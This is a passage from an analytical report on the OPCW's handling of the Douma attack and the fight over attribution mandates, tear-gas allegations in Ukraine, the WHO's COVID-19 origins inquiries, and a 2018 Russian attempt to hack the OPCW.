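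Some of this affects how much weight the objections deserve. Someone who has not seen the later laboratory results is less able to judge what they mean. The inquiry also reported that Inspector B had confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed to the interim report as published. This is good evidence that the OPCW did not publish it over his objection, but it does not explain who had changed the earlier draft, or why. Henderson's 500-metre assumption was a mistake whether or not he had broken the rules.

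*OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (*Antiwar.com*, 2020) criticises the inquiry for focusing on confidentiality and not addressing the substance of the leaks. The website is partisan, but it was right on this point. In its *Note Verbal* of 16 April 2020, the Syrian Mission to the OPCW sent the organisation a list of questions about the inquiry and asked it to publish them. The scientific answers came in 2023, but the complaint about the editing has never had an equally detailed public answer.

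### The blocked briefing and the cost of secrecy

In October 2020 Russia, which held the presidency of the Security Council, invited José Bustani to speak about Douma. Bustani had been the OPCW's first Director-General until 2002, when the United States led a campaign to remove him. In 2019 he had heard Inspector B's account at a private panel. Western members objected that he had left the OPCW many years before the attack and had no direct knowledge of the investigation. Three members voted to hear him, six voted against and six abstained.

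The objection was reasonable, since Bustani had no first-hand knowledge of the samples or the cylinders. But after the vote, Russia's ambassador read his statement aloud anyway, and critics could now also say that Western governments had silenced a former head of the OPCW. Letting him speak and then having the FFM's experts reply would probably have done the organisation less harm.

The OPCW could have included the internal dispute in its final report in March 2019. Its Director-General, Fernando Arias, later said that the organisation encouraged "serious and professional" internal debate, but the report did not mention any. An annex could have set out Henderson's calculation beside the FFM experts' reply, and the toxicologists' doubts beside whatever later advice had overcome them. Many courts publish dissenting opinions with the majority's ruling, and readers do not usually see this as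 a sign of corruption.

There are good reasons for caution about publishing dissent in an annex. Identifying witnesses in Syria could have endangered them, and inspectors may speak less freely if governments can read what each of them said. Russia and Syria would also have quoted any published dissent. But they quoted it anyway, and in 2019 there was no technical reply printed beside it. An unsigned annex that left out witnesses' details would have avoided most of these dangers. It would also have given undecided readers less reason to suspect a cover-up, though it would not have persuaded Russia.

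Governments mostly kept their earlier positions after the IIT's report, although it contained far more evidence than the FFM's. This suggests that a late finding has limited effect. Syria's foreign ministry said the report lacked any evidence, as Sight Magazine reported. When Arias presented it to the Security Council in February 2023, several members questioned the team's credibility, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. The United States accepted the finding and called for accountability, according to *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use* (Rozei, 2023).

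### Since the fall of Assad

People who argued that the attack was staged had long cited testimony from Douma. In 2018, doctors and other hospital staff said publicly that they had seen no victims of a chemical attack. At the January 2020 meeting where Henderson spoke, Maxim Grigoriev, the head of a Russian foundation, presented his own investigation, based on 15 witnesses.

In January 2025, the month after Assad fell, medics from Douma who had treated the victims told the news agency AFP that Syrian security officials had pressured them into giving false testimony about the attack. People in Syria now have reasons to say what the new government would like to hear, so these statements deserve scrutiny too. But they fit what the IIT reported in 2023, while Assad was still in power, that medical staff and first responders had faced threats and coercion. The new accounts make the earlier denials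 much weaker evidence.

Syria has changed its position most clearly, as its new government has dropped its predecessor's blanket denial of chemical attacks. Russia and the two former inspectors do not appear to have withdrawn their objections.

Engineers cannot examine the cylinders again. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an airstrike had destroyed them the month before. Syrian archives and former air force personnel may now be more useful. According to Sight Magazine, the IIT identified four alleged perpetrators in one air force unit but did not publish their names. A flight log or a crew member's testimony could help settle how low the helicopters flew and what they carried, which the simulations could only estimate.

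## The fight over who may name the perpetrator

States have fought for a decade over who may name the perpetrator of a chemical attack, since a laboratory result rarely threatens a government until someone attributes the attack to it. Before June 2018, the OPCW could report that someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria but had no mandate of its own to say who. Another body had that mandate until it closed in November 2017, after Russia refused to let it continue. The OPCW gained the mandate in June 2018, when its members outvoted Russia, and the team it set up as a result later blamed the Syrian air force for the Douma attack.

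### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

On 7 August 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) of the UN and the OPCW. The JIM had to identify the people, groups or governments behind attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) had confirmed or judged likely. Russia risked little by agreeing, although Syria was its ally. The JIM could only report, Russia could veto any punishment, and the mandate would lapse unless the Council renewed it. Islamic State was also using mustard gas at the time, so the Syrian government was unlikely to be the only one accused.

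By June 2017, according to TRT World, the JIM had held government forces responsible for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and had found that Islamic State used mustard gas. It did not find enough evidence to assign responsibility in the other five of its nine initial cases, which suggests that its investigators were not simply looking for someone to blame. In February 2017 Western governments proposed sanctions over the chlorine attacks. Nine Council members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia, China and Bolivia voted against, and a veto by either Russia or China was enough to defeat the proposal.

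The JIM then investigated the sarin attack of 4 April 2017 on Khan Sheikhoun, which killed more than 80 people. Its report was due on 26 October and its mandate ran out on 17 November. On 24 October the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Bolivia voted against, China and Kazakhstan abstained, and Russia vetoed the extension. Russia argued that members should read the report before deciding. That was a fair point, since the mandate had more than three weeks left, but the United States also had a good reason to want the vote before the report came out, so that the JIM's survival would not depend on whom it blamed.

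Two days later the JIM reported that it was confident Syria had released the sarin. It relied on a crater typical of an aerial bomb, evidence of Syrian aircraft nearby, and chemical markers linking the sarin to an ingredient from Syria's stockpile. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the crater and had taken no samples when they visited the airbase from which the bomber allegedly flew. It also cited hospital records, disclosed by the JIM itself, that showed 57 patients admitted before the attack. The JIM had not determined whether this pointed to staging or to careless record-keeping in an emergency. The JIM should have pursued the question, but wrong admission times would not explain how sarin with those markers reached the town.

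Russia vetoed a second American text on 16 November. The vote was again 11 to two, with China and Egypt abstaining. A rival text that Russia supported would have made the JIM investigate Khan Sheikhoun again. It won four votes, with seven against and four abstentions. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to give the talks more time. Twelve members voted for it, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China abstained. The JIM's mandate expired that night.

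### The argument at the OPCW

No country has a veto in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where every member has one vote. If the Conference can't reach consensus, it decides matters of substance by two thirds of the votes cast for and against. Britain led the call for a special session in 2018, after the attack on Douma and the poisoning of a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. On 27 June the Conference gave the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, the job of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24, and the decision needed 71 votes to pass.

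Russia argued that this was illegal. It said the Chemical Weapons Convention assigns the Secretariat technical work, such as inspecting factories and analysing samples, and does not authorise it to name a culprit. It added that such an accusation can lead to sanctions or force, which are the Security Council's business, and that members who wanted to add a new power should have amended the treaty. Russia was right that no article plainly grants the power. But a single vote against an amendment blocks it, so requiring one would have given Russia and Syria a veto they do not have in the Convention's ordinary votes. Russia had also just used its veto to close the Security Council's own investigation.

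Supporters relied on Article VIII, under which the Conference oversees the Convention, promotes its purpose and reviews compliance, as the OPCW (2026) recalls in its fifth attribution report. They could also cite an annex that requires inspectors to report any information that might help identify the origin of a chemical weapon. The 2018 decision borrows this language when it tells the Secretariat to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. Reporting such information can come close to naming a country, as when a chemist reports that sarin contains impurities typical of one country's production.

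Naming an air force unit goes further than reporting impurities, so the legal case depends mainly on the Conference's general authority. That authority seems sufficient, because the resulting Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) has limited powers. According to the OPCW, it cannot assign criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. It establishes who did what, and governments or courts decide the consequences.

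The political objection is harder to answer. Fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members voted for the change, and it ended the habit of agreeing the budget by consensus. Russia and its allies tried to cut off the IIT's money and to reopen its mandate, and lost each time:

| Date | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Secretariat to identify users of chemical weapons in Syria | 82 | 24 |
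| November 2018 | Budget for 2019, with money for the new work | 99 | 27 |
| November 2018 | Russian and Chinese plan for a group to review the new powers | 30 | 82 |
| November 2019 | Budget for 2020, including the IIT | 106 | 19 |
| July 2020 | Executive Council decision condemning Syria | 29 | 3 |
| April 2021 | Suspension of some of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 |

### The five reports

The IIT began work in June 2019 and excludes incidents on which the JIM had already reached a final conclusion. The OPCW gives the places and dates of all five reports. The casualty figures for Ltamenah come from the passages quoted by Al-Bab (2020), and those for Saraqeb from the BBC's *Syrian air force behind 2018 chlorine attack on Saraqeb, OPCW finds*.

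| Report | Incident | Chemical | Held responsible | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin, chlorine, sarin | Syrian air force | At least 16, 30 and 60 affected |
| April 2021 | Saraqeb, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 12 affected |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 43 killed |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State | 11 affected |
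| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 35 injured |

The first report led to a formal penalty. Its team leader, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, said that attacks like those on Ltamenah would have taken place only on orders from Syria's higher military command, as TRT World reported. In July 2020 Western governments asked the Executive Council to condemn Syria and demand a full declaration of its weapons programme, according to Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). The Council agreed, with nine abstentions, and gave Syria 90 days. Syria did not comply, so in April 2021 the Conference took away its right to vote, sit on the Council and hold office in the organisation, with 34 members abstaining. The penalty was mild, but it was more than the Security Council had done after any of the JIM's findings. That same month Syria's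 foreign ministry had dismissed the second report as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. In November 2023 the Conference also recommended that members block transfers of certain chemicals, equipment and technology to Syria.

The fifth report, on Kafr Zeita, was the first that the IIT produced with the Syrian government's cooperation. In February 2025, two months after Assad fell, the first IIT member to enter Syria travelled to Damascus with the OPCW's Director-General (OPCW, 2026). The new authorities then gave the investigators full access to the country and original documents about the incident. The IIT concluded that a helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped a chlorine cylinder near a cave system, about 300 metres from a hospital.

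The finding rests partly on evidence collected while Assad was still in power, not only on documents from his successors, who have an obvious interest in proving his guilt. The OPCW had kept the remains of the cylinder on its premises since April 2017, and the FFM had published its findings on the attack in January 2022.

### Investigations beyond the veto's reach

The veto applies only in the Security Council, and other parts of the UN can set up investigations without the Council's consent. On 21 December 2016 the General Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create an investigative mechanism for Syria, usually known as the IIIM. It collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes and prepares files for criminal cases. It can't charge or try anyone, so its files are useful only if a court somewhere has jurisdiction. The IIT has to share its information with the IIIM, so the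 team's findings can reach prosecutors in countries such as Germany and France.

Russia called the IIIM illegal too. It argued that the Assembly had no power to prosecute, could not create a body with powers it lacked, and had intruded on a matter already before the Security Council. The last point has some basis in the UN Charter, which restricts the Assembly's recommendations on disputes that the Council is handling. The claim about prosecution is weaker, because preparing a file does not force any state to do anything.

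The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, can set up a commission of inquiry by simple majority. It created one on Syria in August 2011 by 33 votes to four, with nine abstentions, and one on Ukraine in March 2022 by 32 to two, with 13 abstentions. These commissions can say publicly which side carried out an attack. They can also identify individual suspects, but usually keep the names confidential. They cannot convict anyone, compel a witness or impose a sanction. In September 2017, the Syria commission blamed the Syrian air force for the chemical attack on Khan Sheikhoun, seven weeks before the JIM did. Russia's vetoes removed the investigators who specialised in chemical attacks and reported to the Security Council, but did not stop other UN investigators from naming Syria.

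### Tear gas in Ukraine

The IIT's mandate covers only Syria, so no OPCW team has the job of naming whoever uses chemical weapons in Ukraine. Most allegations there concern CS, a tear gas that the Convention lets police use but bans as a method of warfare. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that Ukraine alleges Russia regularly uses it to force soldiers out of trenches and buildings into the open, where they are easier to attack. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals.

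In May 2024 the OPCW considered the allegations "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine then requested technical assistance, which the Convention offers to any member. The first case concerned an incident on 20 September 2024 at a border guard position near Illinka. Ukraine had already collected the samples and was holding them in its own custody (OPCW, 2024). Two designated laboratories found CS in a grenade and in the soil beside it. The second case covered three incidents in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025). In the third case, the laboratories found CS or related compounds in grenades, soil and vegetation, and very low levels on the frame of a drone (OPCW, 2025). Ukraine (2026) told the Executive Council that samples from all three visits had tested positive for riot-control agents.

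None of these reports named a user. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the Secretariat told the Council that tracing the grenades to their source had never been part of its job, which was only to establish if such grenades were present along the front line. Some coverage named Russia anyway, including Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*. The OPCW had not drawn that conclusion, though readers may infer it because Russia is the obvious suspect when gas is used on a Ukrainian trench.

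Ukraine then turned to another provision of the 2018 decision, which lets the Secretariat help a state investigate a chemical attack on its own territory, including by helping to identify the perpetrators. On 17 November 2026 the Secretariat circulated Ukraine's own 79-page report on the Illinka incident. Ukrainian investigators concluded that a Mavic 3 drone had dropped a Russian-made RG-Vo grenade on the observation post, and that Russian forces were responsible. Their evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. They also traced this type of grenade from a Russian state factory through a military arsenal to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Two days later Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least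 seven chemical grenades in the area between September 2024 and January 2025.

The OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed CS in the samples. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), the OPCW's Secretariat also judged that Ukraine's procedures for collecting samples, examining digital evidence and maintaining the chain of custody were consistent with its standards. The OPCW did not itself find that Russian soldiers had dropped the grenade. Nor did it confirm Ukraine's count of more than 14,000 cases, since the national report investigates only one. Investigators can store and examine a video correctly and still misjudge who filmed it, so approving their procedures does not confirm their conclusions.

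Britain blurred this difference at the annual Conference a week later. Its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, went from the Secretariat's approval of the methodology to the claim that "the conclusions are clear". It then called for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible", which would be unnecessary if the OPCW had already identified them. On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the EU made a similar request, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

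Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, replied that the report was based on "a fabricated publication" from a fake Telegram channel that no longer existed, and on photocopies whose origin nobody could verify. He added that the material could not be confirmed or refuted (TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*). If so, he could not know that it was fabricated. The origin of the evidence is still a serious question, because outsiders can't check the original post once a channel disappears, and a Russian-made grenade alone doesn't prove that Russians dropped it, since armies capture each other's weapons. But Ukraine also has the recovered grenade and the contaminated soil. The main alternative explanation is that Ukrainians planted the evidence at their own position. Russian responsibility is much more likely, but so far only an interested party has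 made the case for it.

Russia's position on the Secretariat's role has also shifted. In 2025 its diplomats argued that technical assistance covers only an assessment of chemical incidents, without interviews or other investigative work, according to TASS. In July that year Russia requested its own technical mission to help investigate alleged Ukrainian attacks (TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*). Russia had argued for eight years that the Secretariat had no right to name a culprit, but by September 2026 Tarabrin was pointing out that it had still not named one, according to Balakirev (2026) in *В России усомнились в честности экспертов ОЗХО, бравших пробы на Украине*.

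Ukraine wants the OPCW's members to create what its foreign minister called an "effective attribution mechanism", according to Anews' *Germany accuses Russia of using prohibited chemicals against Ukraine* (2026). A new team modeled on the IIT would need another two-thirds vote. On 24 November Russia lost an election for a seat on the Executive Council with 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*). If the same 46 countries opposed a new team, supporters would need 92 votes, which looks achievable. This estimate is rough, because a government may reject Russia as a council member and still abstain on a new power to accuse it.

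The new team's mandate would have to cover accusations against both armies to avoid being one-sided. Fenin (2026) reports in *Следствие везли* that Moscow expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027. If they work under the same limits as the teams that went to Ukraine, they could confirm that a chemical was present but could not say that Ukrainian soldiers had used it.

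## The WHO, outbreak alerts and the inquiry into the origins of COVID-19

To the OPCW and the IAEA, verification means that inspectors check what a government has told them. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on outbreaks that WHO's members adopted in 2005, it means information that a state gives WHO to confirm the status of an event on its territory, according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A country's own health authorities also carry out or supervise any "inspection" under the Regulations. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019, WHO heard about it quickly but depended on China for nearly everything it knew. It later had to negotiate with China again to study where the virus had come from.

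### What the Regulations allow

A government assesses an outbreak by asking whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, a deadline the Council of the EU reproduces from Article 6. A government that puts off the assessment can therefore notify WHO long after the first patient falls ill and still meet the deadline.

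WHO can act on news reports, messages from doctors or tips from other governments without waiting for a notification, though it must then ask the affected state for confirmation. The state has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply, with whatever information it has. If the state turns down WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other governments.

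The Director-General can also declare a public health emergency of international concern, after taking advice from a committee of outside experts. In 2020 this was the strongest alarm available to WHO under international law, as Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus later explained in a briefing (WHO, 2023). The affected state can argue its case before the committee but cannot veto a declaration. However, the Regulations give WHO no right to enter the country to investigate, and they set no penalty for a false answer.

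### The first weeks of January 2020

On 31 December 2019, WHO's staff in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. It alerted other governments on 5 January. WHO's right to act on unofficial reports had worked roughly as its drafters intended.

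The content of the alerts was a bigger problem than their speed. On 14 January, WHO repeated on Twitter that China's preliminary investigations had found no clear evidence of transmission between people. The same day, a WHO expert said limited transmission was possible, but she had no independent data from Wuhan to settle the question. China confirmed transmission between people on 20 January, the day that staff from WHO's offices in Beijing and Manila began a two-day visit to the city. The emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January.

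Evidence about the source was already disappearing. Many of the first known patients had links to the Huanan Seafood Market, which sold live wild animals as well as fish. According to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), local officials took their first samples there on 30 December, and the authorities closed the market for disinfection at the start of 1 January. Closing it was sensible if the market was spreading the disease. But traders had probably already removed many of the animals that investigators would later want to test, and no outsider was there to record which ones.

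### A joint study with China

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked WHO to help find the source of the virus. That July, WHO and China agreed terms under which Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, and an international team would then review the results with them and write a joint report. The international team had 17 members, most of whom arrived in Wuhan on 14 January 2021. The visit lasted four weeks, two of them in quarantine.

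The joint team ranked four ways the virus could have reached people. It rated infection through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely", direct infection from a bat or other original host "possible to likely", infection through frozen food "possible", and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, had first used the phrase "extremely unlikely" at a joint press briefing with Chinese officials in February, according to Devex's *Wuhan COVID-19 virus lab leak 'extremely unlikely'*.

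The team had not done the work needed to rate the hypothesis extremely unlikely. When the report was published on 30 March, Ben Embarek said that the team had not carried out a full investigation or audit of any laboratory, and that its conclusion rested on hours of discussion with laboratory staff and managers (WHO's *Press briefing by the international team studying the origins of the COVID-19* (2021)). He added that laboratories had not been the main focus. These limits are good reasons to leave the hypothesis unrated.

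The report also gave frozen food an odd rating, two steps above a laboratory incident on a five-step scale. It said that infection from imported frozen products "would be extraordinary in 2019", when the virus was not yet widespread (Moritsugu, 2021). China's government favoured the frozen-food explanation because it allowed the virus to have come from abroad. Ben Embarek defended further study of frozen meat from Chinese wildlife farms, a more plausible route, but the report put this under the same heading as imported products.

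Tedros told member states on the day of publication that he did not believe the assessment behind the laboratory finding was "extensive enough", and offered to send specialists on further missions (UN News' *COVID-19 origins report inconclusive* (2021)). The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had already expressed "real concerns" about the study's methods and process, according to Axios' *Long-awaited WHO-China report inconclusive on coronavirus origins* (2021).

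### The price of joint authorship

The scientists reached every rating by consensus, so the Chinese half of the team could block any wording it disliked. Many of its members worked for the government whose laboratories and markets were under suspicion. Ben Embarek argued at the March briefing that agreement made the report stronger than one with "two or three different sets of views". That would be true if everyone had been free to disagree, but in a Danish television documentary that August he said that his Chinese counterparts had at first wanted no mention of a laboratory. He said they later accepted a mention on condition that the report did not recommend specific studies of the laboratory hypothesis.

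The international half of the team also had a weakness. One member, Peter Daszak, ran EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that had long worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. His expertise was relevant, but he had a personal stake in whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

WHO would still have lost a great deal by refusing China's terms. The study gave outsiders information on 174 people who fell ill in December 2019, and previously unpublished results from more than 900 swabs taken at the market. The team mapped the market's stalls, traced some wildlife sellers' suppliers back to farms, and matched early virus sequences to the patients they came from. It also asked Chinese scientists for further analyses and got some of them. In early 2021 the pandemic was still killing thousands of people a day, so WHO had reason to avoid a complete break with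 China.

WHO was therefore right to accept joint fieldwork, but it should not have accepted a joint verdict on the laboratories. The international and Chinese teams could have published their data together and rated the hypotheses separately, or stated that nobody had yet assessed the laboratories. China might have rejected either arrangement, but WHO would then at least have had to choose openly between getting the data and keeping its conclusions independent.

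### A new group without access

In July 2021, Tedros asked China for the raw data that the first team had not received (Ravelo, 2021). WHO also proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected the plan. The next month, WHO said a review of the joint report had found too little evidence to rule out any hypothesis (UN News, *UN health agency urges support for new COVID-19 origins studies*, 2021).

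That November, WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), whose 27 members served in a personal capacity. It met 52 times, according to WHO (2025), and published its main report on 27 June 2025. China had no veto over the text, but SAGO had no right to enter the country and worked without original raw data from any source.

The report openly recorded disagreement, which the OPCW had failed to do after Douma. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia withheld their names from it, as did a fourth scientist, who resigned. A footnote records that the Cuban member objected to evaluating the possibility of a laboratory incident.

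SAGO concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could neither confirm nor exclude a laboratory accident. It found no good evidence for frozen food as the source, or for deliberate manipulation of the virus, although it acknowledged that biological data did not rule out manipulation. In *COVID's origins*, an article in *Nature*, 23 of the 27 original members repeated that an animal origin has the most support in peer-reviewed research.

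### The evidence for each hypothesis

Most of the evidence for an animal origin comes from the market. In one study of patients who fell ill before 1 January 2020, 55% had a link to it, and many early patients without a known link lived nearby. Of 923 samples from surfaces, drains and equipment there, 73 contained the virus. Some of the positive samples came from stalls where scientists also found DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. Market animals have also carried the related SARS virus. After it reappeared in late 2003, 14 of 18 animals tested at a market in Guangdong were positive.

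No animal from the Wuhan market has tested positive for the virus. Investigators sampled 457 animals in and around the market, but few belonged to the species most likely to carry it. Raccoon-dog DNA found beside viral RNA shows that the animal and the virus had been in the same place, but an infected shopper could have left the virus there. The link to the market may also look stronger than it was, because early rules made it easier to count people as suspected cases if they had been there.

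The case for a laboratory accident begins with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak started. Since about 2013 the institute had stored a sample containing one of the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. SARS-CoV-2 also has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human cells and which none of its known close relatives has. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance and the institute sought American funding for a project that included adding such sites to bat coronaviruses, but the funder turned it down. The proposal shows that scientists had thought of this work, but there is no evidence that anyone did it.

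Other coronaviruses have acquired similar sites in nature, and nobody has shown that a laboratory held SARS-CoV-2 or its immediate parent before the outbreak. The closest known relative, a bat virus from Laos, is 96.8% identical to SARS-CoV-2, which means about 960 differences in a genome of about 30,000 letters. American intelligence analysts expected a direct parent to be more than 99% identical, which allows fewer than 300 differences. The virus in the institute's freezer was slightly more distant than the Laotian one, so neither can be the direct source.

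A study of blood donors helps to date the outbreak. Chinese scientists followed a recommendation of the joint report and tested stored blood from 32,484 people in Wuhan, and reported no antibodies to the virus before December 2019. If a fraction p of the city had carried antibodies, the chance of finding none among n donors would be

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Here that is roughly 0.009%, or about 1,000 people in a city of 11 million. Even with a perfect test and typical donors, several hundred infections could have gone unnoticed. The result counts against a large hidden epidemic but cannot identify the first case.

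### What SAGO asked for

SAGO listed the information that it or WHO had requested and not received:

- From China, more than 500 virus sequences from early patients, which could show how the first infections were related.
- From China, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, including the farms they came from and how anyone had tested them.
- From China, staff health records, safety documents and details of research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control laboratory.
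- From the United States and Germany, the data behind their intelligence assessments.

China's secrecy is weak evidence for either a laboratory accident or an origin in the wildlife trade, though many people see its refusal to open its laboratory records as a sign of guilt. China also withheld information about market animals, which might have strengthened the case against a laboratory origin. A government that wanted to avoid blame for either a laboratory accident or a badly regulated wildlife trade would hide both sets of records. In April 2025, the Chinese government published a white paper that placed the origin abroad and called the work in China finished.

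SAGO based its conclusion on the "available" evidence, which was partly what China chose to release, sometimes very late. Chinese scientists collected the market swabs in January 2020 but shared the genetic data that revealed the raccoon dogs only in 2023. SAGO had no comparable evidence from inside the laboratories, so it could not fairly weigh a laboratory origin against an animal one.

Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reports critics' view that SAGO had added almost nothing to earlier work. That criticism is fair about new evidence, but the list of refusals is still useful because it shows which records could change the answer and who holds them.

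China's health commission objected to part of the report and said that the report contained nothing contrary to the joint study of 2021 (CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025)). This is wrong about the laboratories, since the finding changed from "extremely unlikely" in the joint study to "cannot be ruled out" in the report. But WHO had published the 2021 finding under its own name, and China could still quote it four years later.

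### The intelligence services disagree

In 2021, four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates their analysis, favoured natural infection with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. By June 2023 the FBI and the Department of Energy both favoured a laboratory incident, for different reasons, while the CIA and another agency were undecided. All the agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon. In January 2025 the CIA began to favour a laboratory incident, with low confidence. Two months later, German newspapers reported that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95%.

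Tallying these agencies' conclusions is a poor guide to the origin of the virus, because the agencies may share sources and most of them were unsure. SAGO's chair, Marietjie Venter, said that the intelligence reports tended to be "very speculative" and "based on political opinions", according to Health Policy Watch. SAGO was right not to rely on conclusions whose evidence it could not see, but without seeing that evidence it could not know that it was merely political. The American and German governments, much like the Wuhan laboratories, asked for trust while offering assurances without records.

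### New rules and a missing member

WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024, and most of the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, a "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. They also require each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. They did not change the definition of verification or give WHO a right of entry.

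The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025, does not provide for inspections either. It deals mainly with pandemic preparation and fairer access to vaccines and medicines. It states that WHO gains no power to dictate national laws or order measures such as lockdowns. The Assembly decided that countries could sign it only after agreeing an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them.

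The United States rejected the amended Regulations in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty. President Trump had already ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office that January, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its lack of independence from member states and the size of American payments. When the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, WHO lost its largest government donor.

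A better origins study would probably not have kept the United States in WHO. President Trump first gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020, six months before the international team reached Wuhan, and President Biden reversed that decision. The joint study did make it easier to believe the charge that WHO deferred to China. The American objections also conflict with each other, because WHO could have relied less on China's word only if it had stronger powers over all its members, such as a right to inspect laboratories that would have applied in Maryland as well as in Wuhan.

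## Hacking and disinformation against inspection bodies

A government can weaken an inspectorate by refusing it records, as China did with WHO, by stealing the inspectorate's own records, or by misrepresenting its findings. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught a Russian team preparing to hack the OPCW's computer network. The next day, Russia's foreign minister gave a misleading account of the organisation's laboratory results.

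The OPCW was then helping Britain with the Salisbury poisoning. On 4 March a nerve agent had injured the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the poison independently. An OPCW team took blood and environmental samples in March, and four designated laboratories analysed them. In a public summary on 12 April, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

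### The car outside OPCW headquarters

Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, landed in Amsterdam with diplomatic passports on 10 April 2018, according to Forces News' *Russia's GRU Accused Of Targeting Chemical Weapons Watchdog And Porton Down*. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* names them as Aleksei Morenets, Evgenii Serebriakov, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin. They put equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic in the boot of a hired car and parked it beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague.

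On 13 April the Dutch military intelligence service stopped the officers, with help from its civilian counterpart and from Britain. The officers tried to destroy their equipment but failed, according to PoliticsHome. Dutch officials escorted them out of the country the same day. They had planned to go next to Spiez, a Swiss government laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW.

According to the American account, GRU hackers in Russia first tried to steal passwords remotely, and if that failed, a team travelled to the target. The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement* adds that hackers in Russia also targeted the OPCW and a British defence laboratory remotely that April. In May they sent OPCW staff emails that appeared to come from the Swiss authorities, so expelling the four officers did not end the attempts.

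The Netherlands, Britain and the United States went public together on 4 October. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), a letter to parliament, the defence minister called publishing intelligence findings an unusual step and said exposing the officers would hamper further operations. American prosecutors charged the four and three other GRU officers, but the charges are accusations rather than court findings. Silicon UK reported that Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the allegations as a "diabolical perfume cocktail" from someone with a rich imagination. Russia's embassy in London said there was no proof, according to The Independent's *Russia cyberattacks*.

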